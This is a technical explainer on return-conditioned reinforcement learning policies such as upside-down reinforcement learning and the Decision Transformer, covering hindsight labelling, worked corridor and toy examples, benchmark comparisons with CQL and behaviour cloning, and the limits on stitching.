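# Return-conditioned policies: agents and language models that are told how much reward to obtain

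## Reward as a training signal and reward as an input

A return-conditioned policy is a rule for choosing actions, usually a neural network, that takes as input the current situation and a number stating how much reward to collect from then on. The network is trained on records of past behaviour by supervised learning, which means fitting it to examples that come with the right answer. Each record includes the total reward earned, and the network learns to act as past runs with that total did. At run time a user chooses the total, and a well-trained network should perform well when given a high number and poorly when given a low one. The best-known designs, upside-down reinforcement learning (2019) and the Decision Transformer (2021), play games and control simulated robots. Some language models work on the same principle but take a marker of text quality instead of a number.

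### A corridor with two prizes

These designs grew out of reinforcement learning, which Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines as learning what to do to maximise a numerical reward. The learner is called the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. At each step the agent receives a *state*, a description of the environment at that moment, and picks an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and produces a *reward*, a single number.

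In a simple example, an agent starts on square 1 of a corridor of six squares, numbered 0 to 5 from left to right. Square 0 holds a prize worth 3, and square 5 holds a prize worth 20. The state is the square the agent stands on, the actions are left and right, and the reward for a step is −1 plus the value of any prize on the square it leads to. Each run, called an *episode*, ends when the agent reaches either prize.

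The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Walking straight to the small prize returns 3 − 1 = 2, and walking straight to the large one returns 20 − 4 = 16, the most this corridor allows. It also helps to have a name for what is still to come. The *return-to-go* at step t is the sum of the rewards from that step to the last one, T:

$$R_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$$

On the direct walk to the large prize the return-to-go is 16 at the start and 17 after the first step, because one of the four step costs now lies in the past. (Many methods also discount later rewards, counting them for less the later they come. The corridor does without that.)

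A *policy* maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. A policy that flips a fair coin on every square reaches the large prize in one episode out of five. Its episodes last four steps on average, and its average return is 2.4. One episode in sixteen goes straight to the large prize and earns the maximum return of 16.

Often the agent cannot practise and has only a log of what others did. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes this setting, offline reinforcement learning, as learning from a fixed and limited dataset of episodes produced by arbitrary policies. It is harder than learning by trial because the agent cannot try other actions to see what they would bring. The *data policy* is the policy, or mixture of policies, that produced the log. In the corridor, if the log holds a thousand episodes by the coin-flipper, about sixty will have a return of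 16.

### Reward that changes the parameters

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the reward to update the policy between episodes. A simple policy-gradient method runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and computes the return of each. It then adjusts the policy's parameters to make actions from the better episodes more likely and actions from the worse ones less likely. Suppose training starts from the coin-flipper. Episodes that begin with a step to the left return 2, while those that begin with a step to the right return only 2.8 on average, because the agent usually wanders and often drifts back to the small prize. The first adjustments therefore favour right only slightly, and the preference grows as behaviour on the far squares improves.

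Value-based methods estimate the expected return from each state, or from each action in each state, and shift the policy towards the actions with higher estimates. In the corridor, the estimates settle at 16 for a first step to the right and 2 for a first step to the left, so the policy steps right.

In both cases the policy takes the square as its only input. The training algorithm uses the returns to update the policy's parameters, so deleting the reward function after training would not change the policy's behavior. *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (Ringer, 2022) compares ordinary reinforcement learning to breeding from the dogs that sit on command and killing the rest, without ever giving a dog a biscuit.

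Writers disagree about how much follows from this. Sutton and Barto write that the reward signal defines the goal of the problem, and that the agent's sole objective is to maximise its total reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, objects that this conflates the quantity that shapes a network with what the resulting network pursues. An agent rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin may end up pursuing binned rubbish rather than the reward itself. Turner later limited the essay's scope to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, without a learned model of the environment. Ringer goes further and treats it as obvious that a trained model's goal will not be to get more reward, on the ground that the model does not even see the reward. A reader commenting on Ringer's essay points out that a designer could give the model the reward, although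 common reinforcement learning methods do not.

### Reward that the policy reads

Return-conditioned policies do something close to that, and they are easiest to understand by starting with *behaviour cloning*, which is supervised learning on recorded actions and uses no reward. At each recorded step, the network receives the state s, and training raises the probability it assigns to the action a that the data policy took. The training objective is to maximise the sum of log π(a | s) over all recorded steps. The trained network imitates the data policy's good and bad actions alike, so a clone of the coin-flipper also flips coins and averages 2.4.

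If some episodes in the log went well, an obvious fix is to sort them by return and imitate only the best. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) includes this kind of filtering in a family of methods it calls *reinforcement learning via supervised learning*. Filtering works in the corridor, but it discards fifteen of every sixteen episodes.

Return conditioning belongs to the same family and keeps every episode. It adds one input to the network, the return-to-go R that the episode went on to achieve from that step, and otherwise trains as behaviour cloning does, maximising the sum of log π(a | s, R). For example, in a poor episode the agent might step right, turn round, and walk left to the small prize, for a return of 3 − 3 = 0. The returns-to-go at its three steps are 0, 1 and 2, which gives three training examples: on square 1 with 0 to collect, go right; on square 2 with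 1 to collect, go left; on square 1 with 2 to collect, go left. These examples are useless for learning to get a high return, but they correctly show how to collect exactly those amounts, because the agent did collect them by taking those actions.

This is *hindsight labelling*, which treats what an episode achieved as if it had been the request, so that every episode becomes an example of success. In *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) point out that actions that led to mediocre returns are optimal supervision for a mediocre policy. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, recall that Barto and Dietterich had seen no general way to turn a reinforcement learning problem into a supervised one. Supervised learning needs the right action as its label, while a reward only indicates how useful the action taken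 was. Hindsight labelling gets around this without identifying the best action. It trains the model to predict which action, taken in a given situation, came before a return of a given size, which the log already records.

At run time the user supplies a *requested return* in place of the achieved return-to-go used in training. If the user requests 16 in the corridor, the policy goes right, since every logged episode with a return of 16 did. If the request is 2, it nearly always goes left. If the request is 14, a policy that has learned the log faithfully will take two unnecessary steps and earn two points less than it could have, because every episode that returned 14 reached the large prize in six steps, including one step backwards.

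Return-conditioned policies use reward first as a label on the data and then as an instruction, but neither use pushes the parameters towards higher reward. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, says explicitly that the method does not try to change the weights to increase reward. Srivastava and colleagues describe the change as a swap of roles. The value function of ordinary reinforcement learning takes an action and outputs an expected return, whereas their function takes a desired return and outputs action probabilities. After ordinary training, the reward function can be deleted. Here it has to keep running for as long as the policy does, because the usual procedure subtracts each reward from the desired return as it arrives.

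Chen and colleagues tested whether the extra input helps by comparing the Decision Transformer with behaviour cloning on recorded motion of three simulated robots. Scores are scaled so that 100 is expert level. The "medium" logs come from a single middling policy. The "medium-replay" logs hold everything an agent did while learning to reach that level, so they mix bad episodes with decent ones.

| Log | Robot | Behaviour cloning | Decision Transformer |
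|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | HalfCheetah | 43.1 | 42.6 |
| Medium | Hopper | 63.9 | 67.6 |
| Medium | Walker | 77.3 | 74.0 |
| Medium-replay | HalfCheetah | 4.3 | 36.6 |
| Medium-replay | Hopper | 27.6 | 82.7 |
| Medium-replay | Walker | 36.9 | 66.6 |

The return input helps a great deal when the log is a mixture, but hardly at all when one policy produced it. This is what one would expect if the input works by picking out the better part of the data. Each number comes from three training runs, but the gaps on the mixed logs are far larger than the spread between runs. The transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) seems to contribute little to these results. In later work by Emmons and colleagues, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises, a small conventional network with the same return input matched the Decision Transformer on most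 of these tasks.

### From hindsight goals to requested returns

Hindsight was first used to learn about goals rather than rewards. *Learning to Achieve Goals* (Kaelbling, 1993) studied agents whose destination keeps changing, such as a delivery robot. Its policy takes the current state and the goal state as inputs. Kaelbling's companion paper, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, explains the step that later authors borrowed. After each move, the algorithm updates its estimate of the distance to every possible goal, whichever one the agent was seeking. A robot that passes the kitchen on its way to the office therefore also learns about reaching the kitchen. With this addition, the method needed about a tenth of the data that standard Q-learning, a value-based method, needed for changing goals. Kaelbling's method was also value-based, since it learned distances and chose the action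 with the shortest one.

Networks that take reward as an input also existed before 2019. Schmidhuber points to systems from 1990 that observed their rewards along with their other sensory inputs. But these were rewards the systems had already received. They had no input for the reward someone wanted them to obtain, and they relied on a second network that predicted rewards.

Three papers brought these ideas together in December 2019. Schmidhuber set out the principle in a report, using commands of the form "get so much reward within so much time". He noted that hindsight provides a lot of training material, because any two moments in a record define a command that the agent has already fulfilled. A single run of a thousand steps therefore yields about half a million examples. Srivastava and colleagues turned the principle into a working algorithm that beat established methods on some tasks.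 Kumar and colleagues developed a closely related method in parallel, but reported that a significant gap remained between it and the best reinforcement learning algorithms. In both experimental papers, the agents gathered their own data as they learned, and were asked for more reward as their results improved.

The Decision Transformer followed in June 2021 and dropped that loop. Chen and colleagues trained on fixed logs and treated an episode as a sequence to continue, as a language model continues a text. In one demonstration, which resembles the corridor, they trained a network on random walks through a small graph, with a reward of −1 for every step away from the goal. When they steered it towards the highest returns, it produced shortest paths, although its training data contained no expert demonstrations.

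Moving reward out of the training rule and into the input raises the question of whether such a policy has reward as its goal. The policy receives a figure for reward as input at every step, so Ringer's argument that a model cannot pursue reward because it never sees any does not apply. But the policy that wastes time to get a return of 14 when it could get 16 is not maximising reward, and an input that steers behaviour is not obviously a goal.

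These policies are also routinely asked for a return that is absent from their training data, because people mostly want them to do better than that data. Practice varies. Srivastava and colleagues tested their agents by requesting the average return of the best episodes so far, which past experience supports. Schmidhuber's more speculative report suggests, as one option, requesting twice the largest reward ever obtained. For the Decision Transformer, according to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), users generally set the opening request above the theoretical maximum. In the corridor, twice the record is 32. No policy could obtain that return, so the log has no example of it, and the action depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

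## How upside-down reinforcement learning and the Decision Transformer work

Upside-down reinforcement learning gives the network the current state and a short command about the future. The Decision Transformer gives it a running record of the episode, including the return still wanted at each step. Both learn from episodes labeled in hindsight with what happened, and both adjust the requested return as rewards come in.

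### Commands and the behaviour function

A command in upside-down reinforcement learning has two parts: the requested return, d^r, and a horizon, d^h, which is the number of steps in which to collect it. Srivastava and colleagues use the name *behaviour function* for the rule that turns a state and a command into action probabilities. For a data policy π they define it as a conditional probability:

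$$B_\pi(a, s, d^r, d^h) = P(A = a \mid S = s,\ R_{d^h} = d^r;\ \pi)$$

Here R with the subscript d^h is the return over the next d^h steps. The function gives the fraction of visits to state s in which π took action a, counting only the visits from which it went on to collect exactly d^r in d^h steps. This is the probability of an action given the return that followed, which differs from the probability that the action will produce that return.

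If the states and actions are few enough to list, counting in the log gives an estimate:

$$B(a, s, d^r, d^h) = \frac{N^a(s, d^r, d^h)}{N(s, d^r, d^h)}$$

N is the number of stretches of recorded behaviour that start in s, last d^h steps and earn d^r. N^a is the number of those whose first action was a. In the corridor, suppose the agent is on square 2 and the command is to collect 15 in five steps. The coin-flipper can do this by three equally likely routes, each with one step left on the way to the large prize. Two of the three begin with a step right, so in a large log the estimate is about 2/3 for right and 1/3 for left.

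Srivastava and colleagues illustrate the function with a toy environment that has four states and no randomness. From s₀, action a₁ leads to s₁ and gives a reward of 2, and action a₂ leads to s₂ and gives a reward of 1. From s₁, action a₃ leads to s₃ and gives a reward of −1. Episodes start in s₀ or s₁ and end in s₂ or s₃, so there are only three possible episodes, and they yield four commands.

| State | Requested return | Horizon | Action |
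|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | 2 | 1 | a₁ |
| s₀ | 1 | 1 | a₂ |
| s₀ | 1 | 2 | a₁ |
| s₁ | −1 | 1 | a₃ |

An agent in s₀ that is asked for a return of 1 should take a₂ if it has one step and a₁ if it has two, because the rewards on the two-step path, 2 and −1, also add up to 1. Without the horizon, the policy would have to split its probability between the two actions. The corridor is ambiguous in a similar way, because a return of 2 can mean the small prize after one step or the large prize after eighteen.

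Every command in the table has one correct action only because of the numbers in this example. If a₂ also gave a reward of 2, a request for 2 in one step would fit both a₁ and a₂. The table has no row for a request for 3 in one step, so both counts are zero and the formula is undefined.

### From counts to a network

Counting requires searching the whole log for every command, and continuous states, such as a robot's joint angles, may have no exact match in it. Srivastava and colleagues therefore train a network to approximate the counts and generalise between them. In their example, an agent that has hit a ball a few times and seen how fast it went should be able to work out that a higher speed takes a harder hit. The network also returns an answer where both counts are zero, though the training data contain nothing to check that answer against.

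To draw a training example, the algorithm picks an episode at random, then a step t₁ and a later step t₂. It adds up the rewards between them to get d^r and counts the steps to get d^h. The network receives the state at t₁ with this command, and the action the agent took at t₁ serves as the right answer. Training minimises

$$\sum_{(\tau,\, t_1,\, t_2)} L\big(B(\cdot, s_{t_1}, d^r, d^h),\ a_{t_1}\big)$$

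where τ is an episode and L is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the recorded action. In their experiments Srivastava and colleagues always set t₂ to the end of the episode. That discards most of the possible examples, but it leaves the network fewer kinds of command to learn, and the tasks scored total reward up to the end anyway.

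At run time, the user sets the initial command. After each step, the program subtracts the reward from the requested return and 1 from the horizon. In the corridor, a request for 16 in four steps becomes 17 in three steps on square 2, then 18 in two steps on square 3, then 19 in one step on square 4. The last step gives a reward of 20 − 1 = 19, so the requested return and the horizon both reach zero.

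The rising request causes no problem on the direct walk. But an agent that wandered for four steps without reaching a prize would then have to obtain 20 in zero steps, and no square in the corridor offers more than 19. During evaluation, Srivastava and colleagues prevent this by capping the requested return at an estimate of the highest return possible in the environment and by keeping the horizon at 1 or more. Among common benchmarks, they saw requests become unachievable in this way only on a lunar-landing task.

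Getting the network to use the command was a harder practical problem. When Srivastava and colleagues simply added the command to the state as extra inputs, results were so inconsistent that they struggled to find settings that worked. Training became considerably more reliable when they changed the network so that the command multiplies its internal signals, which makes the command hard to ignore.

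With that change, the method roughly matched DQN, a well-known value-based algorithm, on the lunar-landing task but trailed A2C, which combines policy gradients with value estimates. It beat both on a game built on Doom. Srivastava and colleagues then withheld all reward until the last step of each episode. The older algorithms became slow or unstable, or failed, while upside-down reinforcement learning kept much of its performance. Its labels are total rewards, and an episode's total doesn't depend on when the reward arrives.

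### Episodes as sequences

The Decision Transformer keeps the subtraction but drops the horizon, and it adds a memory of recent steps. A transformer works on a sequence of *tokens*, which in a language model are words or pieces of words. Chen and colleagues write an episode with three tokens per step, for the return-to-go, the state and the action:

$$\tau = (x_1, \dots, x_T), \qquad x_t = (\hat{R}_t, s_t, a_t)$$

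Here x_t stands for the three tokens of step t. The direct walk through the corridor becomes twelve tokens: 16, square 1, right, 17, square 2, right, 18, square 3, right, 19, square 4, right. Chen and colleagues use returns-to-go instead of individual rewards because the network has to choose its action based on how much reward is still wanted, which it cannot determine from past rewards alone.

Each kind of token has its own linear layer, which converts tokens to vectors of a common length. The network then adds the same learned time-step vector to all three tokens of a step, so it receives the time elapsed but not the time remaining. The transformer uses attention to update each token's vector with information from itself and earlier tokens, weighted by how well certain learned features match. A mask blocks all later tokens, so the network cannot copy the action it has to predict.

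The network predicts each action from its output at the preceding state token, by which point it has received the current return-to-go and state as well as the earlier steps. The loss is the cross-entropy for discrete actions, such as buttons in a game, and the squared difference between the predicted and recorded action for continuous ones, such as forces on a robot's joints. Only the actions count towards the loss. Chen and colleagues found that the network did not need to predict states or returns to perform well.

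If the log contains two quite different actions for the same history and return, the prediction with the smallest squared error is their average, which may not achieve that return. The behaviour function as defined above would instead give each action its own probability.

To run the policy, the user supplies a requested return and the environment supplies the starting state. The network outputs an action, and the environment produces a reward and a new state. The program then subtracts that reward from the requested return and appends the result as the next return token. This loop repeats until the episode ends, and at each step the network receives only the last K steps as input. Chen and colleagues used 20 steps for the walking robots and 30 or 50 for the Atari games.

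### Shortest paths from random walks

In the demonstration on random walks, each step gives a reward of −1, so the best return from a node is minus the length of the shortest path to the goal. The training data were 1,000 walks of ten steps on a graph of twenty nodes.

A log might contain two walks, A → B → D → C → goal and E → B → goal. Hindsight labelling gives A a return-to-go of −4, and gives B −3 in the first walk and −1 in the second. The shortest path from A is A → B → goal, which appears in neither walk.

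In this experiment the network predicted returns as well as actions, and so could set its own request at every node. Chen and colleagues multiplied the network's probability for each return by a factor that favours short paths:

$$P(\hat{R}_t = -k \mid \text{history}) \propto P_{\text{network}}(\hat{R}_t = -k \mid \text{history}) \times (T + 1 - k)^{10}$$

Here k is the number of steps to the goal and T is the maximum length of a walk. The requested return is high but still among those the network has learned to predict from that node. The only return logged from A is −4, and the action paired with it leads to B. The returns logged from B are −3 and −1. With T at 10, the factor gives −1 about nine times the weight of −3, and the action paired with −1 leads to the goal. This works as long as the network treats B the same way whatever came before it.

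Combining good parts of different episodes in this way is called *stitching*. The generated paths were close to the shortest possible, and 15.8% of them were new combinations, while the rest repeated stretches already in the data. The ordinary loop would have done worse in the small example, because subtracting the reward from −4 at A gives −3 at B, and the policy would then follow the detour. Chen and colleagues let the network choose its own requests only in this demonstration, so it makes the Decision Transformer look better than it would in normal use.

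### The 2021 scores and later comparisons

For the Atari tests, Chen and colleagues used 1% of the experience a DQN agent had gathered while learning each game, or 500,000 of 50 million steps. They mainly compared the Decision Transformer with conservative Q-learning (CQL), a value-based method that lowers its estimates for actions the recorded data does not support. Scores are scaled so that 0 is random play and 100 is the level of a professional gamer.

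| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.1 | 104.2 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

The Decision Transformer's lead over CQL on Breakout is weak evidence because its score is an average of three training runs with a spread of 97.5. On Qbert, it reached about a seventh of CQL's score and did no better than behavior cloning.

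The results on the walking robots drew more attention. Each of three robots had a medium log, a medium-replay log and a log that mixed medium and expert behaviour equally. Across these nine logs, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 and CQL averaged 63.9. That comparison has not held up, because Chen and colleagues copied the CQL figures from an earlier publication that used an older release of the logs. Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) reran CQL on the corrected release in *RvS*, and its scores on the same nine logs average 80.6, about six points above the Decision Transformer.

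Value-based methods still mostly do better when reward arrives at every step. *A Comparison Between Decision Transformers and Traditional Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Caunhye and Jeewa, 2025) compared methods on a simulated four-legged robot. With reward at every step, CQL and another value-based method, implicit Q-learning (IQL), beat the Decision Transformer on three of the four logs, and all three methods scored about the same on the expert log. On the mixture of medium and expert episodes, IQL scored 124.2, CQL 107.0 and the Decision Transformer 90.2.

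Caunhye and Jeewa then replaced the rewards with a single label per episode, 1 for the top quarter by return and 0 for the rest. This reversed the order on the same mixture, with the Decision Transformer scoring 120.6, CQL 103.4 and IQL 86.0. A likely reason is that a label of 1 picks out expert episodes, so the user no longer has to find the right return to request. On the other three logs, the change did not give the Decision Transformer the highest score.

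The Decision Transformer has a clearer advantage over CQL when reward is delayed. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, moved each episode's whole return to its last step in the nine walking logs. The Decision Transformer then averaged 75.4 and CQL 40.8. Upside-down reinforcement learning had also done better than its rivals with delayed reward in 2019. However, cloning the best tenth of the episodes scored 78.2 and took about a third of the training time.

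*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* simulates a shop that sets prices to sell thirty perishable items in twenty periods. The Decision Transformer earned 96.3% of the best possible return and CQL earned 92.6%, but plain behavior cloning earned 96.8% because the policy that generated the data was already nearly optimal. When that policy chose prices at random 90% of the time, the Decision Transformer fell to 86% and CQL stayed near 92%.

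Later variants have also surpassed the original 2021 Decision Transformer. In the tables of *Beyond Autoregressive RTG*, the original averages 76.2 on the walking robots, compared with 80.6 for CQL and 83.3 for the best recent variant. On Adroit, a set of tasks in which a simulated hand learns from a few human demonstrations, or from those demonstrations mixed with attempts by a policy trained to imitate them, the original averages 32.2, about twice CQL's 15.6.

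### Which part does the work

The small network that Emmons and colleagues used in place of the transformer has two layers, each 1,024 units wide. It receives the current state and the average reward wanted per remaining step, and has no memory of earlier steps. On the walking robots it does almost as well as the Decision Transformer, averaging 71.7 on the nine logs where the Decision Transformer averages 74.7. On logs of purely random behaviour, both score about 4 and CQL scores about 10, which suggests that the two designs share a weakness.

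Emmons and colleagues had to tune their network carefully. A return-conditioned policy has to represent bad behaviour as well as good, and they found that it worked best with a larger network than reinforcement learning usually requires. They suggest that this partly explains why such policies had looked weak in earlier work. They also tuned the requested return for each task, a setting that value-based methods do not have.

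Changing what the policy was conditioned on affected scores far more than changing the architecture. In one set of tasks, a four-legged robot moves through a maze, and many of the logged episodes cover only part of the route. With both conditioned on reward, the small network scored 25.6 and the Decision Transformer scored 19.8. When Emmons and colleagues conditioned the small network on the goal's location instead, it scored 53.5. On a set of kitchen tasks for a robot arm, the same change raised the small network's score from 1.0 to 54.0.

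Emmons, Eysenbach and Levine (2022) suggest an explanation for the maze result in *Offline RL made easier*. Reaching nearby spots takes nearly the same behaviour, so what the network learns about one goal carries over to its neighbours, whereas similar returns may come from quite different routes. The comparison between goals and returns is not entirely even, though, because the designer must know what the agent is rewarded for in order to supply a goal.

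The transformer matters more on Atari. When Chen and colleagues cut its memory to a single step, the score fell from 267.5 to 73.9 on Breakout and from 106.1 to 2.4 on Pong. The Atari logs mix many policies because they come from an agent that kept changing as it learned. Chen and colleagues suggest that a longer memory helps the network identify which policy produced an episode.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, argue that the transformer needs only the latest return-to-go. The difference between two successive returns-to-go is the reward received in between, as when 16 becomes 17 after a reward of −1. Earlier returns-to-go therefore add only the past rewards, which are redundant if the states and actions already convey everything relevant about the past.

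Their design runs only the states and actions through the transformer. The current return comes in at the end, where it rescales and shifts the output vector h before the network turns it into an action:

$$h' = \gamma(\hat{R}_t) \odot \frac{h - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta(\hat{R}_t)$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of h, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and a single linear layer computes γ and β from the return. The average score over the nine walking logs rose from 75.0 to 82.6, but nearly half of that gain came from one log, where the score rose from 68.3 to 99.4.

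When Wang and colleagues kept the old architecture but hid every return except the latest, the average score barely changed, to 75.3. The redundant returns they blame for the original's lower scores therefore explain little of the gap. Most of the gain must come from the new way of feeding in the return, which acts directly on the output. Srivastava and colleagues had met the same problem in 2019, when a command merely supplied alongside the state had too little influence. The new design did not improve results on the puzzle game 2048, where every version scored 0.93.

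*Beyond Autoregressive RTG*, from the same group, merges the return into the states before or after the transformer. This shortens the sequence by a third and reduces the computation for attention to four ninths of what it was. Its scores on the walking robots are identical to those of Wang and colleagues, so they do not count as a second confirmation. The new evidence comes from the Adroit hand tasks, where the average rises from 32.2 to 53.1. The 53.1 average uses the best of several variants for each task, and the best single variant averages 48.3.

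On these tasks, rescaling and shifting by the current return alone did not work, and the best variants use all the returns in the window. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* attributes this to rewards that jump after tiny hand movements. A sudden reward marks an event that the recorded states barely show, so the past returns are no longer redundant.

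## What a return-conditioned policy computes

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, training leads to the behaviour function itself: the probability of an action given the state and the return that followed. Bayes' rule rewrites that probability in terms of the data policy. Write β(a | s) for the probability that the data policy takes action a in state s, and leave the horizon aside. Then

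$$\pi(a \mid s, R) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(R \mid s, a)}{P(R \mid s)}$$

P(R | s) is the probability that the data policy collects R from state s onwards, and P(R | s, a) is that probability after it takes action a in s. β(a | s) P(R | s, a) is the share of all visits to s in which the data policy took a and then collected R. Dividing by P(R | s) gives the share of visits leading to R in which it took a. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) describes the result as the data policy reweighted by the distribution of future returns.

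### A rare action becomes the usual one

Suppose that in some state the data policy takes action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time. A return of 10 follows A with probability 0.02 and B with probability 0.5. In 1,000 visits to this state, the data policy takes A 900 times and gets a return of 10 on 18 of them. It takes B 100 times and gets a return of 10 on 50 of them. Of the 68 visits that led to a return of 10, 50 began with B, so a return-conditioned policy asked for a return of 10 takes B about 74% of the time.

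Requesting a return of 10 makes B the more common action, although the data policy rarely took it, because that return is 25 times as likely after B as after A. The policy still takes A on about a quarter of its visits because the data policy took A nine times as often as B. An action that the data policy never takes keeps a probability of zero, whatever return is requested. If R is equally likely after every action, the request has no effect and the policy reduces to behaviour cloning.

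P(R | s, a) is also the probability of obtaining R when the data policy makes all the later choices. Suppose A leads to a room with fifty doors and B to a room with two. In each room, a prize worth 10 is always behind the same door, and the data policy opens one door at random, so it finds the prize with probability 1/50 after A and 1/2 after B, as in the example. A value-based method would learn which door to open in each room and assign both actions a value of 10. The return-conditioned policy still favours B, because the data policy rarely finds the prize after A.

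That preference does no harm here. If the policy takes A, the request for 10 still applies in the room with fifty doors. Only one of those doors was ever followed by a return of 10, so the policy opens it. But if the prize moved to a random door each episode, taking A would be a mistake, because no later choice could make up for the worse odds.

The same reasoning covers whole episodes. Suppose the environment has no randomness, the data policy's choices depend only on the current state, and the program subtracts each reward from the request as usual. An action then determines the next state, so P(R_t | s_t, a_t) equals P(R_{t+1} | s_{t+1}), the probability of collecting the remainder from there. Multiplying the action probabilities along an episode τ makes each numerator cancel the next denominator, which leaves

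$$P_\pi(\tau) = \begin{cases} P_\beta(\tau)\,/\,P_\beta(R) & \text{if } \tau \text{ returns } R \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The policy replays the data policy's own episodes with return R, in their original proportions. Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that in an environment without randomness, a request for the best possible return produces optimal behaviour, as long as the data policy sometimes achieves that return. (How rarely it does so determines how much data the network needs.)

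### Exactly this much, or at least this much

The ordinary request is for exactly R, which is why a policy asked for 14 in the corridor wastes two steps. A request for at least R has its own version of the identity. With G for the return that the data policy goes on to collect,

$$\pi(a \mid s, G \ge R) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(G \ge R \mid s, a)}{P(G \ge R \mid s)}$$

In 64 episodes, the coin-flipper in the corridor gets a return of 16 four times and 14 three times, on average. A policy asked for exactly 14 reproduces only the three slower walks. A policy asked for at least 14 reproduces all seven walks in proportion to their frequency, for an average return of about 15.1. The two kinds of request are equivalent at 16, the highest possible return, and asking for at least a very low return is the same as plain behaviour cloning.

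Asking a policy for a return of at least R does not make it maximize return. Suppose the prize behind one of the fifty doors were worth 12 instead of 10. A policy asked for at least 10 would still take B 74% of the time, even though A leads to the larger prize, because the data policy gets at least 10 far more often after B.

Ashley, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022) trained agents to follow such requests in *Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, following a suggestion in Schmidhuber's 2019 report. They added a third part to the command stating whether the agent should obtain less than, exactly, or more than the given return. To create training examples, they paired each episode in a batch with another chosen at random and compared the two returns. Each pairing gives a new comparison, so one batch can supply many more examples than with exact requests.

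The first test was a choice among six levers, where lever i always gives a reward of i. When asked for exactly i, the trained policy mostly pulled lever i. When asked for less than i, it mostly pulled lever i − 1, and when asked for more than i, it mostly pulled lever 6. The second test was CartPole, in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Requests for more than a given return mostly produced only slightly more than that return, while requests for less produced far less.

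Ashley and colleagues suspect that the mix of training episodes explains the difference. In the lever task they kept only the latest 100 episodes, which came to be mostly high-return ones as the agent requested higher returns. In CartPole they kept every episode, including the poor early ones. This fits the identity, because a policy conditioned on a return above R tends toward whichever returns above R are common in the data.

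### Cloning only the best episodes

Filtering a log of episodes by return and cloning what remains amounts to always requesting a return at or above a fixed threshold. For example, cloning the best tenth of episodes gives the data policy conditioned on reaching the return that those episodes reach. This is close to a quantilizer, an agent that samples from the best fixed fraction of a trusted distribution of behaviour. Filtering fixes the threshold before training, whereas the user of a return-conditioned policy can change the requested return afterwards. The two methods should behave similarly for someone who only wants high returns.

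Chen and colleagues checked this by behavior cloning on different fractions of their logs. The robot column below averages results over eight logs. Six are medium and medium-replay logs of walking robots from D4RL, a standard collection for offline reinforcement learning, and two come from a reaching task the team added.

| Method | Robots | Breakout | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone the top 10% | 56.7 | 28.5 | 2.5 |
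| Clone the top 25% | 52.7 | 73.5 | 13.3 |
| Clone the top 40% | 49.4 | 108.2 | 72.7 |
| Clone everything | 39.5 | 138.9 | 85.2 |
| Decision Transformer | 56.1 | 267.5 | 106.1 |

On the robots, cloning the top tenth does as well as the Decision Transformer. On the two Atari games, filtering makes cloning worse, and the Decision Transformer does much better. A tenth of these small Atari logs leaves only about 50,000 steps for learning to play from images.

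Return conditioning learns from all N episodes, while cloning the top tenth learns from only N/10. Brandfonbrener and colleagues explain that the extra data help if poor episodes still carry information about how to act in the environment. A lost game of Breakout, for example, still contains many good shots. Return-conditioned policies also tend to need a larger network, which may cancel part of this benefit.

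When the reward is just 1 for success and 0 for failure, the extra data seem to matter less. Omori and colleagues argue that the return input then only shows which episodes succeeded, so the trained policy should resemble one cloned from the successes. They tested this on two simulated robot-arm tasks, in which 244 of 1,500 and 716 of 3,900 logged attempts had succeeded. Cloning only the successes gave an average success rate of 0.89, compared with 0.86 for the Decision Transformer and 0.45 for cloning all attempts.

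In a delayed-reward test on the walking logs, training the Decision Transformer on only the best tenth of episodes lowered its average score from 75.4 to 72.9. This may mean that the poorer episodes helped somewhat, but the difference was smaller than the spread between training runs.

### Why good pieces stay in separate episodes

Cloning the best episodes cannot reliably do better than the best episode, and return conditioning has nearly the same limit. In an environment without randomness, a policy that follows its request exactly obtains a return that some logged episode already obtained. Doing better requires stitching, which means combining parts of different episodes. Labeling actions with the return from the rest of the episode makes this harder, because an early action's label depends on what the data policy did later in that episode.

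Brandfonbrener and colleagues show this with three states, s₀, s₁ and s₂, and two-step episodes. Two processes produced the log. The first starts in s₀ and picks between two actions at random. Action a₁ leads to s₂, where this process always takes a₀ and gets no reward. The second process starts in s₁, moves to s₂ and takes a₁ there, for a reward of 1. The task is to start in s₀ and earn that reward, which requires choosing a₁ twice.

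No episode from s₀ returned 1, so P(1 | s₀) is zero and the identity is undefined for a request of 1. A request for 0 is valid, but it gives each action a probability of one half. If the policy reaches s₂, subtracting the reward received so far leaves the request at 0, and the policy takes the bad action. More data from the same two processes would not help, because neither ever produces an episode from s₀ that returns 1.

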